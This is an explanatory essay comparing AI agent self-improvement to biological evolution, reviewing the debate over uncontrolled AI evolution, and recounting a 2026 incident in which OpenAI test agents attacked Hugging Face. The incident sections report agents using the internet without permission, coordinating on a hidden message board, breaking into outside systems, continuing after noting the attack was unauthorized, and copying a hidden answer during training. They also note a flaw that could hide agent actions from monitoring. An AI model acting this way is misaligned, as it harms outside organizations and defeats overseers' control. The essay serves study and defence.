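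Notes are much faster, since one agent can record that a command fails and another can read this a minute later. The operator chooses which files the agents share, but agents may find other places to write. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board. Notes are copied less accurately than DNA. If each agent that rewrites a shared summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 rewrites.

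An AI agent consists of a model and ordinary code that supplies its instructions (the prompt), its tools and a procedure for using them. An agent that can write code can change that code without retraining the model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while fixing software.

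Copying a terabyte of model weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. But the copy is practically identical to the original, so there is no new variation to select from until somebody changes it. People do this by training a copy further, merging it with another model or attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters its behaviour. A company can decide who makes these changes if it keeps its weights private, but it can't take the weights back once it has published them.

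### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a hypothetical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a test. They started with one simple coding agent and repeated the following cycle:

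1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts another 50. The most promising agents attempt 140 more, which gives a more accurate score.

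The researchers ran 80 of these cycles, two at a time, in about two weeks. The best agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes to the code around it. These included tools for viewing and replacing part of a file instead of all of it, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

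Each cycle took a little over eight hours, about half the estimated generation time of *E. coli* in the wild. Because two cycles ran at once, no line of descent could exceed about 40 generations. The gain was large for so few generations and such a tiny population.

Selection exaggerated the gain on a second set of tasks, called Polyglot. The best agent improved from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks that the system had also used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. About a third of the apparent gain was therefore luck or a better fit to those 50 tasks.

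Two comparison runs show how much inheritance contributed. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements in coding ability didn't help with later changes, and the early gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified the latest working version, so one bad change held back every version after it.

The archive also let the system get past changes that lowered performance. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, but their later descendants outperformed every earlier agent. In a large population of bacteria, selection would usually have removed a line that had become less fit within a few dozen generations.

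Changing the model did not erase the improvements. The researchers ran the original agent and the best evolved one on models that had played no part in the search:

| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The models are long outdated, but the result suggests that agents could keep much of what they have gained in code when a developer releases a new model.

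People still chose the tests, and the agents couldn't change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits. They saw no sign of malicious behaviour in their agents, although the agent that cheated on a test for fabricated tool use came from this system.

### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, evolves solutions to a problem, not the agent itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs go into a database for use in the next round. To keep the programs varied, the system can maintain separate groups or reserve places for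 different types.

The system doesn't retrain the model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that the whole process happens while the model is in use, so all the gains are in the programs. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has improved on earlier solutions to long-standing problems, including matrix multiplication.

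The length of a cycle depends mainly on the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so total computing time for testing rises in proportion to the number of proposals. AlphaEvolve therefore works best on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could get better at writing code, but the surrounding cycle stayed as people had designed it. Later systems automate more of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, since an agent with a mediocre score may still produce good offspring. *Hyperagents* lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

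### Proposed changes and shared findings

A language model can read an error message and propose a change that addresses it, so it doesn't have to rely on lucky mutations. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls language models "mutation operators" that bring knowledge of the subject, and says that AlphaEvolve does not search at random. Of 80 random edits to an agent's code, most would break it and the rest would almost certainly achieve nothing.

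Proposing changes helps most when an improvement has several parts that are useless on their own. In the earlier example, a million bacteria needed about 1.6 million generations to acquire two such mutations. A language model can write both parts of a two-part improvement in one edit, unless it wrongly rejects the idea.

Agents can also inherit acquired traits. If an agent discovers a better way to search a database and records it, later agents can start with that method, whereas a blacksmith's children aren't born with stronger arms. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives this as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms, along with the ability to improve by design.

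Sharing removes a different limit, the clonal interference that causes large bacterial populations to lose most of their beneficial mutations. If ten lines of agents each find one improvement per cycle, and the improvements are compatible, each line gains ten per cycle when they share everything and only one when they can't share. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares such sharing to bacteria taking resistance genes from other lineages.

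In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent has only one parent, so good features in separate branches stay separate. AlphaEvolve can show the language model several successful programs at once, which gives the model a chance to combine them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a system in which agents improve by sharing experience.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that natural selection explains less about AI evolution when designers can predict the effects of a change and when innovations pass freely between lineages. That seems right, but a process can be less Darwinian and still be faster. A blind search by agents would be slow for the same reasons it is slow in bacteria, and prediction and sharing make the search both less blind and faster.

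### The dispute over evolvable AI

Hendrycks began the current debate in 2023 by arguing that competition between companies and between countries would act as natural selection on AI. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options and will generally do better, so competitors will copy them. Hendrycks expects many rounds of such competition to favour "selfish" agents, meaning agents that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

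Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because people stopped aggressive ones from breeding. A population is *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *goes feral* if it escapes that control. By this definition AI is thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

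Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs. But they think that market competition needn't make AI more dangerous, and they point to aviation, where airlines competed and flying still became safer because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works.

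The April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry makes a similar distinction. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is one example of an ecosystem. In this simulation, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them.

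Müller and colleagues give several reasons to think that breeding offers less protection than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control the animal, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might. When a company publishes a model's weights, many other people can copy and alter the model and select for any trait they like, including the ability to evade filters. Any imperfect attempt to stop AI from reproducing would favour the variants best at getting around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

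In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices and produced very different crops and dogs, so having many selectors should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If criminals select AI for attacking computers, the harm comes from their intentions. Boudry also notes that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control.

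The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it can't escape however well it plays. Agents that can write code and use the internet have more opportunities to escape. Boudry's point about many breeders is stronger, but it concerns what people want from AI more than whether they can stop a variant they didn't want.

In July 2026, Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the original paper had appeared. Müller and colleagues replied that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

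Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked this way, since they selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. But Boudry and Friederich also mention that breeders often produced poisonous potatoes by accident. A farmer can stop planting a bad variety after one harvest, but a faulty AI model may already be running in thousands of copies.

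The two sides also disagree about what to do while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say society should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores a technology's benefits, and blames similar reasoning for deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. But Boudry takes the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe seriously and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

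### Proposed thresholds

Rana and Singh think that the line between breeding and an ecosystem will be hard to govern unless regulators can measure when a system is crossing it. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist;
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or merging parts of itself;
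- whether rewards, markets or other pressures select among the variants;
- how much access it has to things such as browsers, cloud computers and robots.

Developers would have to record the ancestry of their agents and couldn't release one that could obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also have to test whether agents shut down under unfamiliar conditions and be able to revoke agent variants.

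This proposal would make the dispute easier to test, but it doesn't yet contain many numbers, so a regulator would still have to decide how much of each property is too much. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has the first four properties, although its designers kept it isolated and chose its tests. Adding cycle length would be useful, because a system that produces a new generation every eight hours could go through about 90 generations between monthly inspections.

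### Who controls copying, and how reliably

Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. They disagree about how close it is, which depends on who controls copying and how reliably. One test of human control is whether copying would continue without human help. Maize would soon disappear without farmers because its seeds stay attached to the cob, while rats would keep reproducing.

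AI agents currently depend on people, as maize does. Somebody pays for the computers they run on, and most copies would stop if the payments did. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction or authorization. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. To persist without people's deliberate support, as rats do, such copies would also need to keep obtaining computing power. The ban on acquiring cloud computing may therefore be the most important of Rana and Singh's thresholds.

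The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports a recommendation that control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete", but imperfect control could still achieve a lot. Suppose an escaped agent and its copies each make 0.9 copies on average before defenders remove them. Each escape then produces nine copies on average before the line dies out. If one copy in a thousand is a variant that defenders can't remove quickly enough, a hundred escapes would produce an average of 0.9 such variants. If defenders can reduce the average to 0.5 copies per agent, each escape would produce only one copy on average, and a hundred escapes would produce 0.1 such variants. But if agents make more than one copy each on average, their numbers can keep growing, and the defenders' measures will favour the variants that evade them best.

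The number of generations that evolution needs is less reassuring if each generation is short. Boudry says in one essay that a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection to arise, and mentions millions in the other. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a thousand generations would take about a year and a million would take almost a thousand years. If a generation lasted one minute, as in Hendrycks's more extreme scenarios, a million would take less than two years. Selection probably couldn't work that fast, but agents that design their own changes might need far fewer generations.

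If some agents go feral, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins outright, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Defenders have usually updated their software long before a new virus could infect every computer. But Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation, so defenders have mostly had to keep up with human programmers writing new viruses. That is probably easier than keeping up with agents that rewrite themselves every few hours.

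## How quickly people noticed and stopped AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI took 12 days to recognize that its own agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they entered its main systems. Both times are shorter than the months or years a new vaccine or pesticide takes, but the agents did the most damaging part of the attack in only hours.

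### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI agents find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and stay off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part.

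The first signs appeared two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not finish its task because a file was missing, so it left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note, and the place where it was stored became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, some agents were using the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the internet use around that time.

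A month later, on 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the system that held the message board. OpenAI took the system offline the next day, which also removed the board, although the people in charge of the response didn't yet realize it existed. OpenAI's technical report says that testing resumed on 7 July. About a day later, by the evening of 8 July, the agents had set up another board.

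Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened between 7 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. At most about 6% of the agents therefore used the board.

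Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get private data out of Hugging Face. After a second agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of others stopped their other work and joined the attack. By that afternoon, the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the messages on the board. If we think of the method as a variant, it spread from one agent to a majority of the active population in less than a day.

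Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. As far as Hugging Face could tell, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests.

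Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### Reconciling the dates

Some accounts say the attack began on 8 July and others say 9 July, mostly because of time zones. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It was the evening of 8 July in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, when the first action took place. Accounts that give 11 to 13 July count only the period when agents were inside Hugging Face's main systems.

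The sources also give different dates for OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face. Willison's timeline, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, puts it on 16 July. OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July, which is probably right. Either way, OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the attack had exposed its data.

OpenAI made the connection only after a separate alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems. While investigating, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.

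The table shows how long before 20 July each sign appeared.

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI recognized its role |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents | 12 May | 69 |
| OpenAI team sees message board and internet use | About 26 May | About 55 |
| Staff trace an alert to the agents | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents overload the system | 4 July | 16 |
| Attack begins | 8 July | 12 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack | 16 July | 4 |
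| Alert that leads to the discovery | 19 July | 1 |

People at OpenAI saw the agents communicating eight weeks before they understood what it could lead to, so noticing the communication was not the main problem. Much of the delay came from deciding what the signs meant and whether they justified stopping a test. In June the alarm worked and the run continued, so a better alarm might not have helped much.

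### What the attack shows about trial and error

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, or one every 22 seconds on average. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, most of these actions failed. The failures did little to slow the attack because each attempt used almost no resources and other agents were already trying something else. Hugging Face named "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced" among the things AI agents change.

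The volume of the agents' activity also made it hard for people to follow. The agents wrote the 70,000 messages in just over five days, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 24 eight-hour days to read them all.

Hugging Face sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 groups of related actions, but even those groups were not independent attempts, because later actions used what earlier ones had found. The records may also be incomplete. We therefore can't use them to calculate a chance of success per attempt, as in the earlier examples with 30,000 agents.

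The search was not blind either, because the agents wrote out their reasoning, made plans and divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the message board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noticed that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud service, they ran it as a simulation that changed nothing, whereas a bacterium cannot try out a mutation before living with it.

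The attack is therefore good evidence that agents can search quickly and in large numbers, but little evidence of how well they would do without reasoning. It is also evidence for two of the channels of inheritance described earlier. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Retraining seems to have been the second channel. OpenAI found that related kinds of cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model, and that in at least one case the training had rewarded an agent for copying a hidden answer.

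OpenAI's ordinary products might not have behaved this way, because the tests ran without many of the safeguards that the company gives its customers' agents. OpenAI later found that the rate at which agents tried to compromise the systems around them during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Impossible tasks also made the behavior worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

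Human intervention was only part of the reason the attack ended. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company had already fallen sharply by the morning of 12 July. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their tasks. If the runs had been longer, Hugging Face might have faced many more agents on 13 July.

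### How long other incidents took to become public

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack unusually quickly. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 publicly reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from first action to disclosure was 70 days for incidents between July 2025 and September 2026.

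The true median is probably longer, because the list leaves out incidents that have not yet come to light. The most recent incidents appear only if somebody disclosed them quickly. For example, an incident from August 2026 that takes a year to surface would be missing from a list made in October.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | From 8 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 and 13 days |
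| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | October | About 3 months |
| OpenAI model's internet access | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, and OpenAI later apologized. Anthropic's models got into the systems of three real organizations during tests, and the company has since disclosed at least one more such case. The Philadelphia incident was less serious, though still unpleasant for those affected. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in a police form about an unsolved killing.

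These delays include the time a company took to notice an incident and the time it took to tell anyone, so an agent wasn't necessarily active throughout a long delay. But a long delay gave the affected organization less chance to check for damage, replace its passwords or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Victims often don't find out for themselves. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported in October that agents under test had entered the live systems of Indian organizations and read confidential records. None of those organizations noticed, and in every case the AI company told them, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity in July and has since informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity. Hugging Face detected its intruders within days,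 but it may be better at this than most organizations.

### How long AI laws take to apply

AI laws take far longer to come into force than any of these incidents lasted. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and to August 2028 for others.

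American states have been quicker. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and applies from January 2027.

Nobody needs a new law for each incident, so it would be a mistake to compare these times directly with the four and a half days of the Hugging Face attack. California's law, which was in force throughout the summer of 2026, requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. New York's law will allow 72 hours. But both periods start only when the developer knows about the incident, so neither would have shortened the 12 days that OpenAI took to recognize its role.

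In principle, existing laws can apply immediately. The security expert Bruce Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law from 1986. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, since no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. State officials have moved faster than legislators. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about five weeks after the company admitted its role.

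A legal response that takes years is most likely to fail if the technology changes in ways the law didn't anticipate. A duty to monitor agents and report incidents should remain useful for longer than a rule about one model, much as handwashing works against bacteria regardless of which drugs they resist.

### Stopping and changing every copy

An AI company can come close to stopping all of its own agents, while doctors have no similar way to stop all the *Staphylococcus aureus* in a hospital from dividing. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut off 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The company also stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked anyone from restarting them.

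Finding every copy took longer. OpenAI's teams reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down an overlooked version from the same family. Even a company that controlled all the copies needed about ten days from the first alert to be reasonably sure it had stopped them, although most had stopped much sooner.

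AI agents are still much easier to control than bacteria. If a doctor kills 99.9% of a billion resistant bacteria, the remaining million can multiply. But a forgotten copy of an AI model does nothing unless somebody runs it or it finds a way to keep running.

A developer can also change how every copy behaves. If the ChatGPT instructions and software really make agents 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around them, adding those instructions and software would reduce the risk as much as running about 99% fewer agents. Better training might reduce it further. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was a real organization. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but they continued anyway.

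### Using AI to investigate

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models helped the company spot the attack by sorting through warnings from its systems. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the attackers had done. This took hours instead of the usual days.

Defenders can't always use the best models for this. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers. It now recommends that organizations choose and test such a model before they need one, which is another case of preparation reducing response time.

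AI can also look for weaknesses before an attack. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also discovered a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the fixes.

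Working out why agents misbehaved takes longer than stopping them. The METR and Redwood report came out 37 days after OpenAI recognized its role, and it covered only one week of events. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that restarts its agents before the investigation is finished may not know whether it has fixed the cause.

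### Training pauses

OpenAI paused development twice in the three months after the Hugging Face attack. In the first pause, it stopped training the model responsible on 25 July, five days after identifying its agents as the attackers. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, 39 days after it identified the attackers.

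The second pause began much sooner after its trigger. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the same day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. (The headline of KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with a different set of incidents, which OpenAI disclosed at about the same time.)

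OpenAI took 12 days to respond to the earlier incident and less than one day to respond to the later one. Some improvement seems likely, because the company had strengthened its monitoring and its staff knew what to look for. But two incidents are too few to show a trend, and the September one was much smaller. OpenAI was also still finding older incidents that it had missed.

The September pause covered OpenAI's internal use of its most advanced models as well as training, so agents based on those models made no further attempts while staff repaired the systems around them. This is probably the most important difference from the biological cases. A pathogen keeps adapting while people work on a countermeasure, but paused agents get no more time to search, however long the repairs take.

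The ability to pause only helps if somebody uses it. OpenAI could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, which would probably have prevented or delayed the attack. But a company that stops loses ground to competitors that continue, and if it has to pause after every suspicious event, it may start to treat more of them as harmless.

### Where central control ends

Hugging Face had noticed the attack by 13 July but could not switch off the agents, because they ran on somebody else's computers. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time but didn't know that they were attacking Hugging Face. It took until a week after the attack ended to connect it to OpenAI's agents. A reliable way to trace an agent to its operator, and a contact who could stop it at any hour, might have saved more time than a faster shutdown procedure.

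When an agent runs on publicly released weights, there may be nobody to contact who can stop it. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can ignore a request to stop, and the developer can release a safer version but can't make people use it. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open ones, to soon be about as capable as its July agents. If OpenAI is right, the next such attack could come from an operator who doesn't want to stop it.

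CERT-In found criminals using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Attacks that used to take days from entry to final damage now took a few hours. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* describes a campaign that the security company GreyNoise reported in September, in which AI-directed attacks on one kind of printing software reached 395 organizations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had administrator control of the network seven minutes after getting in.

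Seven minutes is too short for most people to read an alert and decide what to do. But the attackers did not gain that level of control at most of the organizations they entered, and in at least one other case a firewall blocked them before they got in. Defences already in place did not need anyone to respond that quickly.

When nobody can withdraw a model from use, defenders have to protect each system separately by fixing flaws, limiting what each password gives access to, and replacing leaked passwords. These measures work against any model, but an organization has to apply them thoroughly. CERT-In found that attackers returned within days to victims who had not cleaned up completely, and got further the second time.
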